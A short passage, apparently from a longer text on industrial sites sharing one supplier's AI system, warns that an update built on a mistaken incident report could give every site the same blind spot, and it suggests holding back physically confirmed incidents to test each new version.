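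If most of the works buy their AI system from one supplier, an update based on a mistaken report could also give all of them the same blind spot. A few works could keep out of the pool some incidents whose causes have been confirmed by physical evidence, and test each new version on them before the other works install it.
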